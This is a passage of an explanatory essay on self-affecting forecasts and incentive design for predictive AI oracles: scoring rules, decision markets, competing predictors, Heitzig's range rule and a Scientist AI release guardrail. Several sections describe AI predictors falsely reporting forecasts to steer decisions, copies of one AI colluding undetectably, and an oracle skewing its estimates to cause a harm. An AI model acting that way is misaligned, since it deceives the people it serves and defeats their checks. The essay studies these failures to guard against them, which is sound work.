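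For example, suppose the two groups are the same size and all the patients used to receive radiotherapy. Six-month survival was 60% with slow-growing tumours and 40% with fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% in the first group but falls to 20% in the second. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy causes more deaths among the patients the model ranked low.

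In simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also found policies that helped patients but lowered the AUC. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat high-risk patients successfully, the outcomes of high-risk and low-risk patients become more alike, so the model distinguishes between them less well.

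Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model is no longer calibrated, since only 20% of those patients now survive. But the heart-attack model lost its calibration by helping patients, so a failed check doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatments. Either it didn't change who received treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

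They prove these results for a simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They use no real patient data, so the results show that a harmful model can look accurate but don't show how often this happens.

Retraining can make this kind of harm worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on older records gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, so the patient goes without it and dies. When the developers retrain the model, the new records show even lower survival after transplants, because such patients no longer receive ECMO. The records therefore seem to confirm the hospital's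 policy, and they no longer include treated patients whose outcomes could show that it was wrong.

### Prices that officials act on

Market prices also contain forecasts, and officials sometimes use these prices to decide when to intervene. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses what happens when traders expect this. Prices adjust to the expected intervention and may then reveal less about whether it is needed.

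Suppose a share in a mediocre bank is worth £7, and a share in a troubled bank is worth £4, or £7 if the regulator rescues the bank. The regulator can tell the two banks apart only by their share prices, and it rescues any bank whose share price falls below £5. If shares in the troubled bank trade at £4, the regulator will rescue it and they will be worth £7, but if they trade at £7, there will be no rescue and they will be worth £4. The minister faced the same problem with an announced probability. If traders expect a rescue and pay £7, both banks have the same share price and the regulator can't tell which one needs help. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, that regulators want to see a very low price before they intervene in Citibank, but that the price might go up if the market expects them to intervene.

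Traders may also stop looking for bad news. Someone who discovers that a bank is in trouble can normally profit by betting that its shares will fall, but a rescue would remove the profit. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) shows that when a government learns from prices, it can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know, and that being more open with the market may weaken that incentive further.

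Central banks face a similar difficulty with inflation forecasts. Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and adjusts its interest rate until private forecasters expect 2%. If they trust the bank to succeed, they will forecast 2% whatever happens to the economy. The bank then can't learn from their forecasts which interest rate it needs. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any rational-expectations equilibrium. Looser rules based on forecasts are particularly likely to allow several equilibria.

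Both groups of economists conclude that officials need information of their own. Bernanke and Woodford say a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy. Such a model can supply a conditional forecast of the inflation to expect at each interest rate. Bond and colleagues find that market information and the officials' own information are complementary. Their earlier paper, *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (2006), finds that whether bank supervisors can use prices depends critically on how much less they know than the market. If inspectors could distinguish the troubled bank from the mediocre one, the regulator wouldn't have to read a price of £7 as a sign of health. These results come from models of markets and don't measure how much information real prices lose when officials act on them.

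### Judging a warning that somebody heeded

Suppose the forecaster gives the minister both numbers, the minister releases the fuel, and there is no shortage. A critic says that there was never any danger and that the minister wasted £10 million.

The quiet week is very weak evidence about who is right. It was certain if the critic is right and 95% likely if the forecaster is. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the forecaster's chance of being right at 49%. Even after ten releases and ten quiet weeks, that chance falls only to 37%. Ten quiet weeks without a release would be much stronger evidence and would reduce it to 3%, because the forecaster gives each of them only a 70% chance. Yet if the minister acts on the forecaster's warnings ten times, the forecaster will probably get a reputation for false alarms.

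The forecast of 5% with a release is easy to judge. Over 100 weeks with a release, there should be about five shortages. Nobody should score the forecast of 30% on those weeks, because it described what would happen without a release. It can be scored only when the minister does nothing, and a minister who believes the forecaster never will in a risky week. (Paying the forecaster to be honest about the untested number is a separate problem.)

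There may still be other evidence about the 30%. If motorists bought 10 million litres during the week and the ordinary suppliers delivered only 8 million, the city would probably have run short without the reserve. Unless the release itself encouraged people to buy more, this refutes the claim that there was never any danger, though it doesn't prove that the risk was 30%. Similar cities that released no fuel also provide evidence, unless their ministers held back because they knew they had plenty.

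The minister could also withhold the reserve in some risky weeks, chosen at random. Twenty such weeks would usually be enough to tell a 30% risk from a 10% one, since they would produce about six shortages at 30% and two at 10%. But if the forecaster is right, withholding the reserve would cost an extra £15 million a week on average, or about £300 million for the whole test. For a rarer or more serious harm, nobody could justify a test like this.

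A cheaper approach is to test whether having the forecasts helps. For clinical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They consider this safer than comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model, since other policies may also have changed. In the petrol example, a government could give the forecasts to ministers in half of a group of cities. If the other ministers never released fuel, the average cost of a risky week should be about £15 million in the cities with forecasts and £30 million in the rest. The trial would show whether the forecasts led to better decisions, but a forecaster who exaggerated the risk to 60% would do just as well, because the ministers would release the same fuel.

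## Getting honest forecasts for each possible action

Each week the petrol minister either releases the reserve or keeps it, so the outcome tests only the forecast for the action taken. The forecaster can influence the minister's choice with a false forecast for the other action, and the outcome will never show that it was false.

Suppose that in a milder week the risk of a shortage is 8% without a release and 1.3% with one. Keeping the fuel has an expected cost of £8 million and releasing it about £11.3 million, so the minister should keep it. An honest forecaster then expects a Brier penalty of 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. If the forecaster instead reports a 30% risk without a release, the minister releases the fuel and only the 1.3% forecast can be scored. The forecaster's expected penalty falls to about 0.013, and the city's expected cost rises by about £3.3 million.

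Conditioning on the action doesn't prevent this. The forecaster can't change either risk, but can still influence which of the two forecasts will count.

### One expert and a client who picks the best forecast

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, a good outcome has a 50% chance after action 1 and a 25% chance after action 2. The client takes whichever action has the better forecast, and pays the expert by the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what then happened. The expert can report honestly, or can claim that action 1 has only a 20% chance of success:

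Honest, so the client takes action 1: 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693
Understates action 1, so the client takes action 2: 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562

The expert does better by lying, which halves the client's chance of success. The expert's record would still look perfect, because the forecast for action 2 was right.

Othman and Sandholm studied the case where there is one expert and the client always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that the expert always does best by revealing the best action and its true forecast, with no reason to lie about the others. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the scores, so it can't give a higher score just because things went well.

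Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for clients who may react to forecasts in any way. Suppose the risk of a loss is 50% after action 1 and 10% after action 2, and the client takes action 2 only if the expert puts its risk at exactly 12%. If the expert is honest, the client takes action 1 and the expert's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the expert says 12%, the client takes action 2 and the expected penalty is about 0.09, so even the forecast that is tested against the outcome is false. Ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts in this way even if the client gives every action some chance of being chosen.

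An expert can also gain from steering when the client pays for improvements on an earlier forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager choosing between two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert reports 70% for A but pretends that B's chance is lower than that, the manager hires A and the expert expects to be paid for a ten-point improvement. The expert steers the manager towards the developer it knows more about than the earlier forecasters did, whether or not that developer is easier to predict.

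### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues propose to fix this by having the client choose an action by a lottery that gives every action some chance, then divide the expert's score by the chance of the action drawn. If an action has a 1% chance, its forecast is scored one time in 100 but counts 100 times as much. The expert therefore expects the same total score as if the client tested every action separately, and can't raise it by changing the lottery's odds.

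Suppose the minister pays £10,000 × (1 − (p − y)²) for each forecast before this adjustment. In the original petrol example, where the risks are 30% and 5%, the minister wants to release the fuel but must sometimes keep it:

| Chance of keeping the fuel | Largest payment if the minister keeps it | Average extra cost to the city per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £100,000 | £1.5 million |
| 1% | £1 million | £150,000 |
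| 0.1% | £10 million | £15,000 |

An honest forecaster expects £7,900 for the no-release forecast in every row. But the payment the minister must be able to make grows without limit as the action's chance approaches zero. A minister who can pay at most £1 million has to give each action at least a 1% chance. With 100 possible actions, the lottery would have to give each exactly 1%, so the forecasts would have no effect on the choice.

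In return, the client gets an honest forecast of the full range of outcomes for every action. Chen and colleagues also prove that no lottery that leaves out an action can do this. Two experts who disagree only about an action the client will never take expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

The proof assumes that experts care only about their average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk may not value a 1% chance of £790,000 at £7,900. The client also has to know the exact probability that it will choose each action, which is easy with a lottery but hard if a committee decides. If an AI system in training takes an action 0.1% of the time, it would have to make about 100,000 decisions to produce 100 tested forecasts for that action.

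The bigger difficulty is that the client has to keep a promise to occasionally take a worse action. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then is not credible. If one of the actions might kill people, promising to take it even rarely would be indefensible.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by asking experts to forecast an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The client can then score every expert without first choosing an action. This depends on finding a good proxy for the consequences of the actions the client doesn't take. The idea comes from methods that score people against one another's reports, and those methods can reward everyone for giving the same wrong answer.

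### Paying the expert a share of the result

A client who drops the requirement of symmetry can pay the expert more when things go well. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a client can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without a lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) find in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the payment rules that produce honest recommendations all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project.

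Suppose each share pays £1 if the project succeeds. The client offers shares at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily, so that buying x shares costs x²/2 in total. (The expert may buy fractions of a share.) If the recommended action succeeds with probability q, the expert expects:

xq − x²/2

The expert's best choice is to buy x = q shares, which gives an expected profit of q²/2. The number of shares the expert buys therefore reveals q, and the expert wants to recommend the action with the highest q. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert expects £0.125 from recommending action 1 and £0.031 from recommending action 2.

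With more than two outcomes, the client can't learn all their probabilities this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule always produces an honest recommendation, the expected value to the client is the only thing about the recommended action's outcome that it can give a strict incentive to report. Any further reward for accuracy would favour predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad one. Under the version of the Brier score they use, where higher is better, an honest expert would score 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

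Boeken and colleagues found a way to also get an honest forecast for the chosen action, if the client knows that the best action beats every other by at least some margin Δ, on a scale where the client's value runs from 0 to 1. The client pays the expert the value of the result plus Δ times an accuracy score that also runs from 0 to 1. The accuracy bonus is too small to make a worse action attractive, but it gives the expert a reason to report the chosen action's probabilities correctly. The forecasts for the other actions remain unchecked, so the minister would learn that the risk is 5% with a release but would have no assurance about the 30%.

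Payment by results also requires the client to put its goals into numbers in advance. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or its ability to report honestly. An AI oracle rewarded according to the city's recorded costs would gain from any answer that lowered the recorded figure, including one that led somebody to falsify it. The designs that gave an oracle no stake in what happens after people read its answer were meant to avoid this kind of incentive.

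### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the client's freedom to take the best action, but uses at least two predictors. Each gets its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, whatever one gains the other loses, so the competition is zero-sum.

To see why steering gains nothing, recall that a forecaster's expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and that the second term is what rewards predictable events. If two predictors report p₁ and p₂ for the action the client takes, then:

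Predictor 1's expected score = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q) cancels out because a predictor that steers the client to an action that is easy to predict makes its rival's task easier by the same amount. In the milder petrol week, if both predictors are right about the release, a predictor that tricks the minister into releasing the fuel expects a score of zero, the same as if it had been honest.

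But a predictor that gains nothing from lying might still lie. The client therefore also needs a suitable way of combining the forecasts, and one that works is to be optimistic, which means using the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson then proves that the client takes its best action in every equilibrium, with honest forecasts for that action. The proof considers two kinds of lie:

- If one predictor makes a bad action look best, a rival can give the true forecast for it. The optimistic client still takes that action, and the rival wins.
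- If one predictor understates the best action, a rival can report it honestly. The client then takes it, and the predictor that understated it loses.

Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong in equilibrium, but not wildly wrong. If a predictor's forecast for an action were far enough off, a rival could gain by making that action look attractive and then beating the bad forecast once the client took it. To get honest forecasts for more actions, the client can choose at random among only the actions it is willing to take, which avoids the risk of taking a catastrophic one under Chen and colleagues' lottery.

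Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed, because an entry like "release the reserve" leaves open how much fuel to release and where, and a forecast could still influence those choices. But a detailed list may contain thousands of actions. Hudson shows that the client can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half to keep, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions. The client can also do it with a single comparison, by first asking a predictor which action the client will end up taking and then comparing that action with all the others together.

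### Where the competition could fail

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose that, in the hiring example, one predictor knows that developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time, while its rival thinks the chance is 50%. Both know that B's chance is 80%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and both score zero. If the better-informed predictor claims that A's chance is 81%, the optimistic manager hires A. The predictor's expected score is then 0.2² − 0.11², or about 0.028, so it expects to score higher by lying than by reporting honestly.

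Averaging the forecasts would make this lie unnecessary, but a smaller one would work. The better-informed predictor could tell the truth about A and put B at 30%. The averages would then be 60% for A and 55% for B, so the manager would hire A and the predictor would expect to score 0.04. Competition removes the reward for steering the manager toward a predictable action, but a predictor can still gain by steering the manager toward the action its rival understands least. Hudson lists the case where predictors have different information as an open theoretical question, and thinks it matters less when both predictors are part of the same model.

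Two predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. But if they agree to report the same false numbers, they score exactly as well as two honest predictors. Either could win by breaking the agreement. However, if both were copies of one AI system that had some other reason to favor a particular decision, they might have little incentive to beat each other, and the client couldn't detect the collusion from their scores.

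The predictors also have to reach an equilibrium, which can be a bad one when there are several of them. Suppose four predictors say that action 1 has no chance of success, when its true chance is 50%, and correctly give action 2 a 45% chance. The client averages their forecasts and takes action 2. One predictor acting alone could raise the average for action 1 to at most 25% and lower the average for action 2 to about 34%, so it can't change the decision and gains nothing by telling the truth. Hudson proposes using only two predictors, relying on groups of predictors to change their reports together, or leaving one predictor out of the average at random from time to time. The optimistic client avoids this problem but ignores the less favourable forecasts even when the predictors disagree, which may be hard to accept in practice.

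A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether competing predictors might try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that this would hurt them all equally, so the effect would cancel out. That seems right when their forecasts agree. But if one says 70% and the other 50%, and one of them can affect the event other than through its forecast, it can win by bringing about the outcome it rated more likely than the other did.

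### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated client with randomly chosen preferences read the forecasts and could take any action, but was more likely to take those that looked better. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn during training how its forecasts changed the client's choice, so it could have learned to steer that choice.

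The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to get two slightly different forecasts that competed against each other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the client took, because the model steered the client towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. The decline reinforced itself because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the model gained by keeping the client away from it, and the less it learned about that action. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy rose on both measures and the client's results kept improving.

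The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the zero-sum versions with training that no longer let the model learn from its effect on the client, much like training on historical data. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as that training, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the model in almost the same way. Competition between two different forecasts removed the steering faster and gave the client better results. Hudson suggests this was because the client tried a wider range of actions. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors, first trained the model on historical data, or let the client choose only among the better half of the actions.

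These results show that the zero-sum score can work in training as well as in a proof. But the two predictors always came from one model, so neither had much private information to exploit, and nothing outside the score gave them a reason to collude. The simulated client also chose partly at random, which by itself gives some protection against lies about unlikely actions. A harder test would use models trained separately on different data and a client who always takes the action that looks best.

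### Scoring the forecast against several outcomes

The reward for predictable actions comes from the q(1 − q) term in the expected penalty, so a client could also try to subtract that term. The client doesn't know q, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate what remains, (p − q)², from repeated outcomes.

With two outcomes, their estimate is just the product of the two errors:

Penalty = (p − y₁) × (p − y₂)

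Suppose the forecaster puts the risk of a shortage without a release at 30%, and the minister keeps the fuel in two similar weeks. The penalty is 0.09 if neither week has a shortage, −0.21 if one does and 0.49 if both do. If 30% is correct, these outcomes have probabilities of 49%, 42% and 9%, and the average penalty is zero. If the true risk is 8%, the average penalty is 0.22², or about 0.048. Luck in one week is independent of luck in the other, so it averages out and leaves only the forecaster's error.

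A correct forecast has an expected penalty of zero however unpredictable the event is, so the forecaster no longer gains from steering the minister to an action whose outcome is easy to predict. The method also works when the forecast changes the event's probability, provided that some correct forecast exists. For the bank whose risk of failing was 0.06 + 0.5p, a forecaster scored by the ordinary Brier score did best by reporting 0%. Under the new method, that report would receive an average penalty of 0.0036, while the self-consistent forecast of 12% would receive an average penalty of zero.

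The client needs at least two independent outcomes for the same action and the same forecast. A forecaster covering 100 similar banks could supply them, but a government deciding whether to go to war could not. The penalty also says nothing about actions that the client never takes. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an expert who steers the client to action 2 with a false forecast for action 1 no longer gains, but doesn't lose either:

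| How the client pays the expert | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for saying 20% for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Log score with a lottery over both actions | −1.255 | −1.479 |
| Log score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.223 |
| Estimated gap between forecast and outcome | 0 | 0 |

The lie fails against the honest rival because an optimistic client still takes action 1. Of the methods in the table, only the lottery gives a strict reason to be honest about both actions.

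### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting such forecasts from many traders through a decision market, which has a prediction market for each action and a rule for choosing an action from the final prices. The project manager would open one market on whether A will finish on time if hired and another on the same question for B. If the manager then hired B, they would cancel all trades in A's market and return the money.

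Chen and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets have a good record of accuracy, but that record doesn't show how well a decision market would do. A trader in an ordinary election market can't profit by changing which election takes place. In a decision market, a trader who knows more than the others about developer A profits from that knowledge only if the manager hires A, and can help make that happen by selling contracts on developer B.

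Cancelled trades also make manipulation cheap. Suppose B's true chance is 80%, A's price is 70%, and a friend of A pushes B's price down to 65%. If the price stays there, the manager hires A, trades on B are cancelled, and the friend gets back all the money spent on selling B. The manipulation costs the friend money only if other traders buy B until its price is above A's again. Those traders would profit, because the manager would then hire B and their trades would stand. A market with many traders is therefore more likely to correct the price than one with few.

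Unlikely actions will probably attract few traders. If the manager has a 5% chance of hiring a third developer, someone who could make £100 by studying that developer expects to make only £5, because the manager will probably cancel the trades. So the market may have the worst information about the unusual options that the client most needs help assessing.

The lottery corrects both incentives by scaling up the payments for unlikely actions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how the client can give the most promising actions a high probability and so come close to always choosing the best. Traders then have the same expected payoff as in separate prediction markets, one for each action. But a contract that would normally pay £1 has to pay £100 if the action had a 1% chance of being chosen, and the trader who sold it must be able to cover that. Traders also don't know the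 final odds when they trade, because later trades can change them. The lottery also only gives traders an incentive to be honest in a single trade, since somebody who trades more than once may first mislead the others and then profit from their mistakes.

If the client won't use a lottery, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results rule out much of what people like about markets. When any expert might hold the decisive information, none can be allowed to profit if the client's project fails, so the market can't let traders bet against it. The client also can't pay experts according to how far their reports move the forecast. An expert whose information proves worthless may have to receive as much as one who changed the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's payment in advance, according to how useful the client expects their information to be.

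Chen and colleagues thought that decision markets would probably need a more credible mechanism than the lottery before anyone could use them in practice. Distant outcomes are another obstacle. The client can return the money from the cancelled markets as soon as it decides, but traders in the remaining market have to leave their money there until the result is known. If the question is how a decision will turn out in 2056, they would have to wait 30 years.

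## Choosing among answers that would each come true, and when to withhold one

Whether the newspaper forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the run will then happen with that probability, so readers can't tell from its track record which forecast it should have published. Paying the forecaster for accuracy doesn't settle the choice between 10% and 90% either, because the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for both.

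### Picking one number

The newspaper could draw the answer at random. If the oracle can't affect the draw, it can't use the choice to steer events, and readers still get a correct number. But choosing between 10% and 90% by coin toss for each of 100 such banks would lead to about 50 runs, 40 more than always publishing 10%. Somebody also has to set the odds. Giving 10%, 60% and 90% equal chances would lead to about 53 runs, and it isn't obvious that 60% deserves the same weight as the others, since it holds only if nobody reacts even slightly differently than expected.

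Another option is to publish the number that leads to the best outcome. Credit rating agencies face a similar choice, because a low rating makes it harder for a firm to borrow, which makes the firm more likely to default. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models this feedback and argues that agencies should consider a rating's effect on the borrower's survival as well as the rating's accuracy. By that standard, the newspaper should publish 10%.

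The good answer may not stay correct, though. In Manso's model, a small shock can lead to a downgrade of several notches or an immediate default, even if the agency rates accurately. Similarly, if bad news about the newspaper's bank adds five percentage points to the risk, whatever the newspaper forecasts, the lowest correct forecast rises from 10% to about 24%. If it adds five and a half points, the only correct forecast is 100%.

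Somebody also has to decide which outcome is best. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of prediction markets on whether a named person will find a partner. A high price makes the person seem desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could influence the result. If the oracle has to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, its developers have to give it the right goals, which they had hoped to avoid by building an AI that only answers questions.

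An answer that helps the person it describes can also harm other people. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* models an agency that tends to rate firms too highly. Those ratings can feed back into the economy and make it less efficient, because they give more struggling firms the chance to gamble on a recovery.

The oracle could instead list the self-consistent answers and let the asker choose one to publish. A person then makes the decision, but that person may not be the one who bears the consequences. The bank's manager would choose 10%, while a speculator betting against the bank would choose 90%.

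It is also unclear whether the chosen number would still come true. Depositors who learn that the manager picked 10% from a list that included 90% may react to the whole list. But they might still coordinate on the chosen number, even if everyone knows it reveals little about the bank. In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) ran experimental investment games with and without a rating agency. They found that where investment affected firms' prospects, ratings worked mainly by changing investors' beliefs about one another.

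*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also discusses a way to get a single answer without choosing among the self-consistent ones. The oracle predicts what would happen if people read a simpler oracle's answer instead. If the simpler oracle's answer is always 50%, the prediction for the newspaper's bank is 47.6%. If it is always 70%, the prediction is 71.8%. Somebody still has to choose the simpler oracle, and each prediction would be wrong by two or three points once published.

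### Heitzig's range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that can give only one result. The rule must require more than that the true probability fall inside the set after people have read it, because "0% to 100%" always passes that test. The sets containing only 10% and only 90% also pass, and neither contains a smaller set that passes, so asking for the smallest set still leaves the oracle to choose between 10% and 90%.

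Heitzig therefore also considers what readers do with the set. A depositor who reads "10% to 50%" may settle on 20%, or on anything between 30% and 40%, and act as if the newspaper had said that. Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopt some part of it. Adopting no part of it counts too, and has the same effect as refusing to answer, so the set always includes the no-answer baseline.

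Suppose the chance of a run is 50% if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle builds its answer as follows:

1. It starts with the baseline, 50%.
2. It works out what would happen if readers adopted 50%. The chance of a run would be 47.6%, so it adds that number.
3. Readers could now adopt 50%, 47.6% or both. Adopting 47.6% alone leads to 44.6%. If readers who adopt both act on the midpoint, that leads to 46.1%. The oracle adds these two numbers.
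4. It repeats the step with the larger set until nothing new appears. The lowest number gets closer and closer to 10% without reaching it, so the oracle also includes any value that the numbers approach.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that this kind of problem has a definite answer. It applies to operations on sets that preserve containment, meaning that if one set contains another, the result for the first contains the result for the second. Such an operation leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set.

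The step above meets the condition automatically, because a larger set contains everything in the smaller one. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this theorem also works when the reaction jumps. In the bridge example, where no single forecast could be correct, the chance of a jam is 80% if nobody publishes a forecast and 20% if drivers read "80%". If drivers always react in one of these two ways, the rule reports "20% or 80%", and one of the two numbers is right however they react to that answer.

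Once the reaction function is fixed, the oracle has no choices left to make. The rule also isn't biased toward high or low probabilities. If the client asked instead about the chance of no run, the answer would be the same set with each probability subtracted from 100%.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A scattered set of numbers is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also gives a version that allows only unbroken ranges. Under two assumptions, the reported range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach starting from the baseline. The first assumption is that the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. The second is that a range never causes a reaction outside those that the individual numbers in it would cause.

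The newspaper's reaction curve rises all the way from 10% to 90%, the only part these examples use. Corrections that start below 60% lead to 10%, and those that start above 60% lead to 90%. A variant of the rule starts with every self-consistent forecast as well as the baseline, then repeats the same steps.

| Chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing | Range under the basic rule | Range under the variant |
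|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 90% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | 10% to 90% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 70% | 70% to 90% | 10% to 90% |

If the oracle may use only whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible ranges. It rounds the ends outwards at each step, so the range can only grow and the calculation must stop.

Heitzig rejects the alternative of reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast, for two reasons. First, the range can exclude the probability that results when a reader adopts a forecast within it. For a baseline of 55%, the range would be 55% to 90%, but a reader who adopted 55% would cause a 53.8% chance of a run. Second, picking the nearest stable forecast serves some outside goal that the question didn't state.

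### Testing the range

The basic rule depends heavily on the baseline. In the table, raising the baseline from 59% to 61% replaces a mostly reassuring range with an alarming one. The variant avoids this, but a range of 10% to 90% gives a depositor very little information.

The start-up example has the same problem. The founder's chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the result back towards 40%. The basic rule, without the restriction to unbroken ranges, gives everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. The variant gives 10% to 90%. A founder who read that would have about a 41% chance of success, almost the same as if the oracle had said nothing.

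Such wide ranges may be uncommon. *Predicting perverse donors* argues that self-confirming predictions are usually close to what would have happened without a prediction. For example, donors can't give more than they have, and they usually have a fairly fixed amount in mind. But it adds that truly self-fulfilling predictions tend to occur where events could easily have gone either way, which is where a small error in the baseline matters most.

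The rule also gives a range when only one forecast would be correct. For the bank whose risk of failing was 0.06 + 0.5p, it gives 6% to 12%, although only 12% would be correct. In Smith's election, the reaction curve slopes downward, so the first assumption fails. If the second still holds, the rule gives 37% to 67%. A forecaster who knows the voters well enough to calculate that range could instead have published 50.8%, which would have been exactly right.

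Rewarding an honest range is difficult too. If the client pays whenever the true frequency falls inside the range, the forecaster will always answer "0% to 100%". If the client also pays less for wider ranges, the forecaster has a reason to report a narrower range than it believes. In Heitzig's design, a neural network predicts a single probability for each report the oracle might make, and a separate search program builds the range from these predictions. The client scores only the network's prediction for the report the oracle actually made, not the range. The network must not learn from how its predictions affect the search.

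However, this leaves the predictions for all the other reports untested, like the forecast for the action the petrol minister didn't take. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. The lack of testing weakens the claim that the oracle has no choice, because the oracle itself estimates the reaction function. An oracle trying to cause a run could put the newspaper's baseline at 61% when it was 59%. Only occasions when the newspaper published nothing could expose the error, and it would take about 2,400 of them to tell the two numbers apart.

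### The Scientist AI's release rule

Bengio and colleagues keep the single number but don't let the Predictor choose it. The Predictor only forecasts the effect of each possible report, treating the report as an intervention. A separate program, the Scaffold, releases answers and looks for a number q that the Predictor would still forecast if q were published.

If several numbers are self-consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by criteria that its developers have written down and auditors can inspect. These may include how closely each number matches its predicted result, how well calibrated the forecasts are on fixed data, and which number leads to the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. In the newspaper example, 10% and 90% match their predicted results equally well, but 10% leads to the lower predicted risk if the specified harm is a bank run. If no number is self-consistent,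 the Scaffold can choose one that is as close as possible to its predicted result. In the bridge example, it would publish 50% and should presumably tell the reader how far that is from the predicted result.

This is still a choice by values, but people can see whose values they are and argue about them. It works less well when the developers have not specified any relevant harm, which may be true of the start-up. Heitzig offers the range rule as a criterion that would leave the Scaffold no discretion, but concedes that the rule produces a set of answers, while the Scaffold releases only one.

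The guardrail then compares the chosen number with silence. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of the specified harm if the system releases the number, and p₀ the probability if it says nothing. The guardrail calculates:

Added risk = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The guardrail counts a negative result as zero and withholds the forecast if the added risk is at least α, a limit the developers set in advance. For the bank with a baseline of 6% and a self-consistent forecast of 12%, the added risk is 0.76. The guardrail would withhold the forecast if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1. If the baseline were 50%, the newspaper's forecast of 10% would pass at any positive α, because publishing it would reduce the risk.

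The predicted harm may be uncertain. Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a range of estimates and using the upper end to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision. This would make the guardrail stricter when the harm is more uncertain.

### What silence does

The guardrail treats silence as the safe default. That is reasonable if silence does no harm, but a city that receives no flood warning won't evacuate. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need a separate analysis. In those cases, the client needs to know the absolute risk of each option, because a dangerous answer can look acceptable when it is compared only with silence that is also dangerous.

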